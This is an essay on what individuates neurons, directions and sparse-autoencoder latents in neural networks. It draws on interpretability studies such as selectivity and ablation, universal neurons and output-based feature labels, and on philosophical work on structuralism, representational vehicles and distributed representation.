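Some layers permit much more drastic changes. Imagine that we copy the activations of h1 and h2 into two further units, u1 and u2, which apply no function of their own. The output is u1 − 2·u2. We can plot the two activations as a point on a graph, with one axis for each unit, and then rotate the axes. For example, we could replace u1 and u2 with

v1 = 0.6·u1 − 0.8·u2

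v2 = 0.8·u1 + 0.6·u2

and compute the output as 2.2·v1 − 0.4·v2. When both inputs are 1, u1 and u2 have the values 2 and 1, while v1 and v2 have the values 0.4 and 2.2. The output is 0 in both cases, and it also stays the same for the other three inputs. Before the rotation, u2 was active only when both inputs were on. Afterwards, that information is spread across both units. Since infinitely many rotations would work equally well, nothing about the network's function makes u1 and u2 the right units to study.

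The same rotation changes the network's output if we apply it to h1 and h2 before their ReLUs. When both inputs are 0, h1 and h2 receive totals of 0 and −1, and the ReLUs turn both into 0. Rotating the totals gives 0.8 and −0.6. The ReLUs keep the 0.8 and turn the −0.6 into 0, so the output is 1.76 instead of 0. The result depends on which axes we use because a ReLU acts on each axis separately.

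A *basis* is a set of axes for describing a layer's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis *privileged* if something about the network's design makes its axes special, which may encourage features to line up with them. Applying a function to each neuron separately makes the axes special in this way, so the ordinary blocks of neurons in a transformer have a privileged basis, while word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) do not. The paper normally reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, so u1 and u2 aren't neurons by its standard.

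*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the activation function is what makes the neuron axes special, using new activation functions that single out different directions. After training, activations clustered around those directions rather than around the individual neurons.

The *residual stream*, the vectors that a transformer keeps for each position in a text, is a harder case. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists it as having no privileged basis, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. Yet a privileged basis tends to emerge during training. Researchers attribute this partly to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on which axes we use. Some networks also multiply each coordinate of the stream by its own learned factor, which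 has a similar effect.

A ReLU gives us a reason to divide a layer into neurons rather than arbitrary directions. But it doesn't distinguish one neuron from another, because every neuron in the layer has the same one.

### Two neurons with the same connections

Suppose that we now split h2 into two neurons, h2a and h2b. Each computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and has an outgoing weight of −1:

output = h1 − h2a − h2b

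When both inputs are 1, the output is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as before. There are clearly two neurons, since ablating either one changes this output to 1 and ablating both changes it to 2. But anything true of the weights, activations or effects of h2a is also true of h2b. Swapping h1 and h2 gave us a different list of weights, but swapping h2a and h2b leaves even that list unchanged.

Exact twins are unlikely in practice because networks start from random weights. If a network did start with a pair of them, ordinary training would adjust both in the same way at every step, so they would stay identical unless some random element in the training affected them differently.

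The twins are a problem for the view that relations make each neuron the one it is. They are equally a problem for the view that formulas do, since the twins have the same formula. They seem to violate the *identity of indiscernibles*, the principle that no two things have all their properties in common.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem about *structuralism*, the view that certain objects are nothing more than positions in a structure. In 1997, Randall Dipert proposed that the world is fundamentally a graph, a collection of nodes joined by edges. Relations can distinguish every node if the graph is asymmetric, meaning that any rearrangement of its nodes would change the pattern of edges. In a symmetric graph, at least two nodes have the same place in the pattern.

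Max Black's example of two identical spheres, a mile apart in otherwise empty space, is symmetric in this way. Some structuralists reply that the spheres are still *weakly discernible*, because each is a mile from the other and neither is a mile from itself. Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007), in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, argue that this reply doesn't cover every case. It works for a graph of two nodes joined by an edge, because each node is joined to the other and not to itself. If we delete the edge, no such relation remains, but mathematicians still count two nodes. Such cases are not rare, since 11 of the 156 graphs with six nodes have at least two nodes with no edges.

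Neurons in the same layer aren't normally connected to each other, so h2a and h2b have no edge between them. Ablation discerns them weakly, since it gives each twin a relation to the other that it doesn't have to itself, but it doesn't explain what makes them two. Ablating h2a along with h2b changes the output for (1, 1) to 2, while ablating h2a "along with h2a" changes it only to 1. These results differ only because h2a and h2b are already two neurons. The same test would separate the nodes in the graph with no edge, since deleting both leaves nothing and deleting one leaves the other.

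Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that nothing further explains why the nodes are distinct, and that having two nodes is part of what the graph is. They regard this as compatible with structuralism, as long as identity and difference count among the relations that make up a structure. They deny that each node has a private "thisness", because swapping the nodes would then produce a new situation, but it gives the same graph.

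Tim Button has objected that we could not know such brute facts, and that things which differ in no property or relation are suspicious as objects. Leitgeb and Ladyman answer that we know there are two nodes because we know which graph we are discussing, and that mathematical practice counts for more than metaphysicians' suspicions. Other philosophers have tried to save the identity of indiscernibles using relations between graphs, but Duguid (2016), in *Graph Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, argues that this fails. A more basic complaint about structuralism dates from 1903, when Bertrand Russell wrote that if numbers are anything at all, "they must be intrinsically something" (quoted in Leitgeb (2016), *A Theory of Unlabeled Graphs as Ante Rem Structures*).

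A more practical reply is that a computer running the network stores the weights of h2a and h2b at different memory addresses, so an engineer can ablate one and leave the other alone. In Black's dialogue, one speaker suggests naming the spheres Castor and Pollux, and the other answers that we would first need a way to say which is which. A memory address meets this objection because it specifies a location in the machine.

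A neuron's address identifies the neuron but not what kind it is, since we could swap the twins' addresses without affecting anything the network does. The address relates the neuron to the computer's memory, not to another neuron's activity. The twins can therefore be distinct without differing in their relations to other components, although we can't tell which is which from a purely structural description of the network.

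An experiment in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) shows that relations are more informative when they are asymmetric. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. He then shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify each one solely from how similar its incoming weights were to those of the others. He compared each network's pattern of similarities with an average from five networks whose order he knew, and looked for the best fit among all 3,628,800 orderings.

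The method identified every output neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off neurons at random during training. In networks trained without dropout, accuracy was 38%, compared with 10% by chance, although these networks recognised digits about equally well. When Lässig used only two of the ten neurons, accuracy fell to chance even with dropout, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions and so can't be used to tell which is which.

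### Finding the same neuron in another network

If the same kind of neuron appears in separately trained networks, its kind is at least partly independent of the network it belongs to. Researchers can't match neurons by position, because their order is arbitrary. They usually run two networks on the same inputs and calculate how closely the activations of each neuron in one correlate with those of each neuron in the other. Correlation ignores scale, so the original h2 and its tripled version would match perfectly. But this method identifies neurons by their relations to inputs and doesn't compare their formulas.

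In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then paired each neuron in one network with the most highly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. (In the layers they examined most closely, a "neuron" is a filter that the network applies across the whole image.) In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some neurons had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one.

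Li and colleagues also paired the neurons strictly one to one, and some matches became much worse. They suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another used five. One-to-one pairing would then match five of the six well and pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. If so, the networks have learned much the same thing about faces but divided it into different parts.

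Matching neurons were much rarer in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations in five versions of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The versions differed only in their random starting points. Some correlation would occur even if the neurons were arbitrary directions, so they measured how well each neuron matched a randomly rotated layer and used this as a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches in the other versions exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

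Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality, compared with 4.16% in the small model. Many of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One, for example, activated when the previous token contained a comma. Gurnee and colleagues chose the conditions most likely to produce matches by comparing models with the same design and training data, so they expected models that differed more to share fewer neurons.

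These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%. At the last point, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33%, and 0.6 would have given 2.41%.

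More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. This is only moderate evidence that they remained the same kind of neuron, because a neuron could stay universal but come to match a different counterpart. Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas ablating all the others changed them very little. This result is surprising because the others outnumber the universal neurons by more than sixteen to one, and other researchers should try to replicate it.

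Researchers also match neurons to merge networks. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks often produces a network that performs poorly, partly because neurons in the same position serve different functions. Several groups, including Ainsworth and colleagues in 2023, therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other before averaging. When Bürgin and colleagues did this with small image classifiers, the merged networks worked reasonably well.

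Bürgin and colleagues then studied networks whose neurons are different by design. In some, each neuron had certain weights that were fixed during training, at the same values in every run. When the fixed weights were large, neurons in the same position in two runs matched almost as well as neurons paired by the best reordering. When they set the fixed weights to zero, the neurons still had different connections, but averaging two runs without reordering their neurons failed.

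How much the fixed weights mattered also depended on the data. In an experiment with artificial data, averaging two networks without reordering their neurons reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points when the inputs varied in 32 independent ways, but by 46.4 points when they varied in two. With so little variation, many neurons' fixed weights had nearly the same effect on the inputs that occurred. Two neurons with different formulas can therefore be almost interchangeable, depending on the rest of the network and the data.

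Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that neurons in two networks must match under certain conditions. The networks must solve the same task, and in each of two adjacent layers, a linear formula plus a constant must convert one network's totals into the other's. Then every neuron that the task "uses" in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network, apart from order and, for ReLUs, scale. A ReLU neuron is used if inputs push its total both above and below zero and its outgoing weights aren't all zero. Each used ReLU neuron puts a kink in what the next layer receives. A linear conversion can't remove a kink, so the two networks must have kinks in the same places.

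By this definition, h2 is used in the exclusive-or network but h1 is not, because h1's total is never negative when the inputs are 0 or 1. Duplicates count only once in the theorem, so h2a and h2b form a single axis. The theorem guarantees a complete match only if the task uses every neuron in the layer. Real language models probably don't meet its conditions exactly, which may be why so few of their neurons have close counterparts.

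The theorem doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no function applied to each neuron separately. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same design compute the same function except for a rotation of this stream. If the models differed only by such a rotation, individual axes of the stream would match across models no better than random directions do.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found that the axes of different language models match slightly better than they do after a random rotation. They compared one small model with others from six families, using 627 sentences, and paired each axis in one model with its most highly correlated axis in the other. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the difference appeared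 in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could find did far better than the models' own axes, so most of what the models share doesn't line up with individual axes.

In a separate test on models at different stages of training, this advantage was close to zero at the start and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may encourage a few neurons to supply most of what appears along a given axis of the residual stream. The axis would then respond to the same things as those neurons, and it would recur in other models if those neurons did. They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, any distinctive character an axis has comes from the neurons that write to it.

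## What activates a component and what it causes

When researchers match neurons across networks by correlating their activations, they compare what activates each neuron. They usually name components by what activates them, too. They run the network on many inputs, collect the ones on which a component is most active, and look for something those inputs have in common. If the inputs are all pictures of beds, they call the component a bed detector. We can call this way of identifying components the *input criterion*.

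Researchers who use the *output criterion* name a component by what it changes downstream. They ablate the component, or artificially raise its activation, and observe how the network's output changes. If raising the activation makes a language model write about hair, they call the component a hair component, whatever normally activates it.

Both criteria depend on a component's relations to other components. Suppose the exclusive-or network is part of a larger image classifier, where x1 is a neuron that outputs 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and x2 does the same for a leash. Then h2 activates on pictures with both a dog and a leash. If we change the earlier layers so that x2 responds to cats instead, h2 activates on pictures with both a dog and a cat. Its formula is still ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), but we would name it differently under the input criterion. The output criterion similarly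 depends on later weights, such as the −2 on h2's connection to the output.

The input criterion also depends on which data we examine. If every picture contains a dog, x1 is always 1, so h2's activation equals x2 and a researcher would call h2 a leash detector. If every picture contains a leash, a researcher would call h2 a dog detector. Ablation results depend on the data too. If no picture contains both a dog and a leash, h2 never activates, and setting it to zero changes nothing.

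Because the criteria depend on different weights, they can give different results. If we set the outgoing weight of h2 to zero, h2 still detects a dog with a leash but no longer causes anything. Training might rarely produce such neurons, however, because it adjusts earlier and later weights together. We need experiments to find out how often the criteria give different results in practice.

### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

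An early and much-discussed test came from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how strongly each neuron or filter in an image classifier favoured one class of picture, using the index

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures.

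Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.095 between units' selectivity and the damage from ablating them in a small network that classified handwritten digits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through highly selective units might be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for simpler properties such as edges or textures.

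Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy doesn't show what single units do. In a network that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a unit that activated on beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much ablating it lowered overall accuracy, but found that it was a good guide to the drop in the worst-affected class.

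So the criteria agree better if we look at the right effect, but they still don't agree completely. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that the class whose performance drops most when a unit is ablated is not always the one the unit is selective for. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ablation can even improve performance on some classes.

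*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives a more striking example of specialised units. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when the researchers removed four of a layer's 512 units, and to 53.5% when they removed the 20 most important for that task. Guessing would give 50%. Removing those 20 units reduced accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is good evidence that a few units can matter a great deal to one class. But the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well the effect could have been predicted from what activates them.

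Leavitt and Morcos also questioned whether ablation was the right test. If several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect even though the job is essential. Ablation also shows only what happens to a network that already relies on a unit, not whether the network needed such a unit in the first place. So they changed training to reward or penalise selectivity directly.

Penalising selectivity improved one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Forcing units to become more selective lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further check indicated that the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations of them.

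These experiments show that image classifiers can work well without many selective units, but not that the selective units in an ordinary network have no effect. The bed unit clearly had one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that single-neuron class selectivity may be a "red herring". This goes too far if it is meant to dismiss such units, but the paper is right that an intuitive label is no evidence of importance.

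A neuron's importance can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons does more damage in the first rounds of training than later. Someone who classifies neurons by this damage might therefore have to reclassify a neuron that is just as selective as before, because the network around it has changed.

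### One neuron on several datasets

The dog and leash example has a real counterpart in BERT, an early transformer language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated particular neurons in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

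Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear label for the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this was common. They used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total, and asked pairs of annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

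Randomly chosen directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, and sentences that are close together there tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction within one dataset are therefore likely to be similar, even if the direction has no general connection with their topic.

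They distinguish such local clusters from *global* concepts, which become more common as we move along a direction from any starting point, and *dataset-level* concepts, which become more common only within the region that one dataset occupies. They looked for both by testing whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Some patterns are therefore global, but most that appear in one dataset don't hold in all four.

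This result is less damaging to the study of neurons than it may seem, because random directions might not do equally well in a layer of ReLU neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 axes of the vector that BERT produces for a sentence. Such an axis is more like an axis of the residual stream, which has no function applied to it separately, than like h2, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well there.

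One response is to choose neurons by their effects. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, and argues that these may behave more consistently across datasets. For each neuron, the texts that activated it most came from at least two sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active in only one kind of text, so choosing neurons by their effects reduces the dependence on data but doesn't remove it.

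### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Recent work applies both criteria to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Each unit, together with its direction, is called a *latent*. Researchers hope that latents will correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do, and they usually label each latent by the texts that activate it.

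Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on the inputs that activate a latent with labels based on its effect on the network's output. They produced the output-based labels by looking at which words the latent's direction would promote if the network converted it straight into a prediction, or at which words became more likely when they raised the latent's activation. They also applied these methods to ordinary neurons.

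Researchers tested each component's description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that fitted the description and others that didn't, and the description passed if the first group activated the component more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the component and had the network write text. Another language model then had to use only the description to tell this text from two others, which the network had written with different components amplified.

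Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining them usually gave the best results on both. The researchers compared the two by hand for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different aspects of the latent that made sense together.

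One component activates mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce text about war. Together, these facts suggest that the component is involved in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher would classify it as a business feature if they knew only what activates it and as a war feature if they knew only its effects, and neither label would be quite wrong.

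Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that some latents lack an input label because the dataset leaves out the inputs that activate them. Researchers call a latent "dead" if nothing in their dataset activates it. The team used the output descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the supposedly dead latents they tested in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the ordinary blocks of neurons. Many needed only a single word after the marker that opens a text.

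In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the disagreement more directly. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its direction most promotes. The latent's *input score* is the proportion of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* is roughly how much more likely the highest-ranked token from the list becomes when they amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

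Few latents in the two language models studied had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and latents in the last third showed the opposite. A latent in layer 8 that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

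The "hair" latent's input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate it most are not on the list of hair words. It might still activate reliably on other words, such as those that tend to come just before "hair", which would make sense in a model that predicts the next word. Arad and colleagues have shown that latents often activate on one thing and promote another. This means that a latent's input and output labels often differ, not that some latents have only inputs and others only outputs.

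The difference matters for *steering*, in which researchers amplify a latent to make a model write about a concept. Arad and colleagues report that after they discard latents with low output scores, steering works two to three times better than in earlier published results. Discarding these latents improved their own results less, raising the score on a standard test from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, but this still shows that output scores add information. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds, across several tasks and methods, that the latents whose activations best correlate with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

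A label may be too broad even as a description of inputs. If all the texts that activate a latent are about watermelons, other texts about watermelons may still fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model texts that activated a latent and having it write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the proportion of these new texts that activate it.

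Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Poorly matched new texts don't seem to explain the failures, because human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, falling from at least 0.92 with about 65,000 latents to at most 0.87 with about a million.

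About 6% of interpretable latents therefore fail to activate on at least half of the texts that fit their labels. The true proportion could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In their largest autoencoder, these exclusions left about a fifth of the sampled latents.

### Whether we can find a vehicle before its content

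If labels are this unreliable, it would help to identify components first and decide what they represent later. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Egan argues in a 2025 book that the vehicles of representation are real physical structures, but that what they represent depends partly on researchers' purposes.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan's account as having three parts. A *realization function* picks out certain physical states of a system as vehicles. An *interpretation function* connects the vehicles with a mathematical function that the system computes. An *intentional gloss* relates the computation to the outside world. For h2, the realization function would pick out the states of the computer's memory that count as an activation of 1, and the interpretation function would connect them with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). "Detects a dog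 with a leash" would be a gloss. Egan thinks such glosses are useful but not part of the theory.

Mace and Roskies object that neuroscientists can't find vehicles without assigning contents to them. Researchers start with something an animal might represent, such as the onset of a cue, and look for brain activity that correlates with it. They then revise their views of the vehicle, its content and its function together. For instance, they may start with a single cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its signals or the activity of a whole population of cells. Because so many signals in the brain could be vehicles, Mace and Roskies think content matters too much in choosing among them for the theory to leave it out.

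In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers need to look for correlations with something like a stimulus. She thinks the stimulus helps determine the content, along with the researchers' goals, but denies that it is the content. A provisional guess about content may help researchers find a vehicle without being essential to it. Someone might guess that certain cells represent edges, use this guess to investigate them, and revise it after learning exactly what activates them. Egan adds that scientists want their theories to hold even in surroundings where the original gloss would not apply.

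Egan seems right that how we find something doesn't determine what it is. This is especially clear for artificial neurons, because we can list them all before we know what any of them respond to. Bolukbasi and colleagues could give neuron 221 three different labels only because they could already pick it out. Sparse autoencoders also produce latents without anyone first specifying which concepts to find.

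But Mace and Roskies have a stronger case when there are many candidate vehicles. Random directions in BERT yielded patterns as often as its neurons did, so researchers couldn't tell from the patterns which directions were vehicles. They could choose a direction because it fits a concept they care about, or because it meets a condition that doesn't depend on content, such as being a neuron or allowing a sparse description. The second option avoids Mace and Roskies's objection, but researchers would then need a reason to believe that the network uses the directions meeting this condition to represent things.

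The dispute is also partly about the word "vehicle". A vehicle is by definition something that represents, so calling h2 a vehicle supposes that it has some content, even though we can pick h2 out without assigning it any.

Egan's position doesn't make components independent of their relations. She insists that the relation between a vehicle and a stimulus, which is usually causal, is an essential part of the theory, and leaves only the content to the gloss. Such a theory could describe h2 without mentioning what it represents, but would still have to describe how pictures affect it through the earlier layers.

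In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston doubts that each content has its own separate vehicle. He rejects what he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", the view that each content in a computation belongs to a distinct part of the brain and that the causal relations between these parts match the steps of the computation. He objects that single cells in areas such as the prefrontal cortex often respond to several aspects of a task at once. Neuroscientists therefore look for patterns across the whole population of cells, often using statistical methods that reduce its activity to a few dimensions.

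Burnston still thinks that vehicles are real. He proposes to distinguish them by how different aspects of a task influence the population's activity, even if every cell takes part in every vehicle. If this is also true of artificial networks, we could list every neuron in a layer without listing its vehicles. We would have to mention what influences each vehicle to tell it from the others, so the input criterion would help determine which vehicles exist as well as what to call them.

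### Classifying by the whole input-output function

Perhaps the trouble comes from using only part of the evidence. We could classify h2 by its formula, which covers every possible pair of values for x1 and x2, instead of by its strongest activations on some collection of pictures. The formula explains why one researcher called h2 a leash detector and the other called it a dog detector. It would be the same if we had never collected any pictures, or if someone changed the earlier layers.

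However, the formula no longer includes any information about dogs or leashes. A neuron with the same formula in a language model might activate when a sentence is both a question and in French, and we would have to put it in the same kind as h2. The formula also omits h2's effect on the output, and including the outgoing weight would add only h2's contribution to the next sum.

A complete formula may also include differences that don't matter in practice. The neurons that Bürgin and colleagues found nearly interchangeable had formulas that differed mainly on inputs the network never received. If we ignore those inputs, we are again classifying neurons partly by the data.

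The reply works less well for directions than for neurons. The formula for the direction (1, 0, 1) is the sum of two neurons' activations, and we learn very little from it unless we know which neurons those are and what they do. The same three numbers could describe a direction for fur in one network and a direction for past-tense verbs in another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues take a broader view of function, in which the concept a feature represents depends both on how the network's inputs activate it and on how it changes the network's outputs. This keeps the information the local formula leaves out, and it removes the conflict between "business" and "war" by including both in the description. But it makes a component's kind depend on the weights before and after it. If someone altered the later layers so that the "trade war" component promoted peace instead, it would represent something else,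 even though it would still activate on the same texts.

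## Distributed representation and the demand for discrete parts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues could ask what the "trade war" component represents because they could pick it out and amplify it on its own. But if a network spreads each piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron carries a share of many pieces, there may be no separate part to label. Philosophers argued about this possibility around 1990, using networks with a couple of dozen neurons, and interpretability researchers now face it in language models.

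### Local, coarse-coded and superposed representations

In a *local* representation, one unit stands for one item. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, gives the example of Rumelhart and McClelland's 1982 model of reading, which has one unit for each word and one for each letter in each position. He then imagines a version in which a pattern of several units stands for each word. The patterns for "run" and "ant" might share some units. The representation of words would then be *distributed*.

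Researchers have used "distributed" in several senses, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder separated in 1991. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his distinctions. In the weakest sense, a representation is distributed if it is *extended*, meaning it uses many units for each item. This makes a network more resistant to damage, since it can lose one unit without losing the item. But an extended representation can still have separate parts. If twenty neurons stood for dogs and another twenty for cats, the two groups would be as easy to tell apart as two single neurons.

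In *coarse coding*, each unit responds to a wide range of circumstances, and the ranges overlap. Suppose unit A responds to objects between 0 and 4 metres away, unit B to objects between 2 and 6 metres, and unit C to objects between 3 and 8 metres. If A and B are active and C is inactive, the object must be between 2 and 3 metres away. No unit picks out that distance on its own, although we can describe each unit's range without mentioning the others.

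Van Gelder thought the most important sense of distribution was *superposition*, in which a network uses the same resources to represent different items. He had already called this the essence of distribution in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*. The shared resources may be neurons, if different items are different patterns over the same neurons, or weights, if one set of weights stores many associations. Superposition comes in degrees, because two items may share only some of their resources. It also causes the most trouble for individuation, since a fully superposed item has no neurons or weights of its own.

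Whether a representation counts as distributed also depends on which items we ask about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network whose input units each stand for a characteristic of an animal, such as having hooves. The representation of a horse is distributed over these units, but the representation of having hooves is local. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define distribution as a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons. They compare calling a representation "distributed" with calling an object "moving", since a representation is distributed relative to a list of items, much as an object moves relative to something else.

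People can often retrieve a memory from a partial description, even if some of the description is wrong. Hinton (1986) pointed out that this is hard to achieve on a conventional computer, which stores each item at a particular address and needs the address to find it. Superposition, which stores items as overlapping patterns, lets a network retrieve them without addresses, but we then lose the easiest way to identify each item.

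### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Even a pattern that represents a single familiar thing may change with its context. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. His best-known example of what this implies is the representation of coffee.

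A network might represent a cup of coffee by activating units for an upright container, a handle, a curved porcelain surface, hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. An empty cup activates only the first three. Subtracting the empty cup's pattern from the full cup's leaves hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain, which should be the network's representation of coffee. But subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee leaves something more like dry brown granules, and if we start with a coffee tree, we get beans.

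Smolensky concluded that there is no single pattern for coffee, only a family of patterns that resemble each other. He was answering Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that an adequate network would have to contain sentence-like symbols, built from parts that can recur in other symbols. Lormand disagrees, arguing that on a careful analysis Smolensky's patterns do have such parts.

The example makes it hard to say how many coffee components the network has. If we identify a component by exactly which units are active, there is a different one for each container. If we group similar patterns instead, we have to decide how similar they must be, and a pattern that includes porcelain has little in common with one that includes branches. The units themselves don't raise this problem, because "hot liquid" has the same interpretation whenever it is active. The network in the example therefore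 still has discrete parts at the level of units, though not at the level of coffee.

### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, considered networks in which even the single units have no straightforward interpretation. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs. The argument has four steps:

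1. Common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and that cause behaviour and other beliefs.
2. In certain networks, the information about each proposition is spread over many weights, biases and units, and each of these also carries information about many other propositions.
3. So no distinct state of such a network represents one particular proposition, and it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition's representation played a causal role on a given occasion.
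4. So if such networks are the best account of human memory, nothing in us is a belief as common sense understands it.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional claim. They thought it was too early to say whether the networks were a good account of memory, and they noted that someone who finds the conclusion absurd could use the argument against the networks instead.

"Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose a belief on its own, and that one belief can be active while another is not. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau might know that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have taken no longer runs. Each fact suggests that the butler is lying. Common sense says that Clouseau may have reached that conclusion from the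 first fact, the second, or both, and that there is usually a right answer about which. Ramsey and colleagues add that a belief can be discrete even if nobody could have it without many related beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about cars, for example, could not believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. So functional discreteness doesn't require a state to have its meaning independently of other states.

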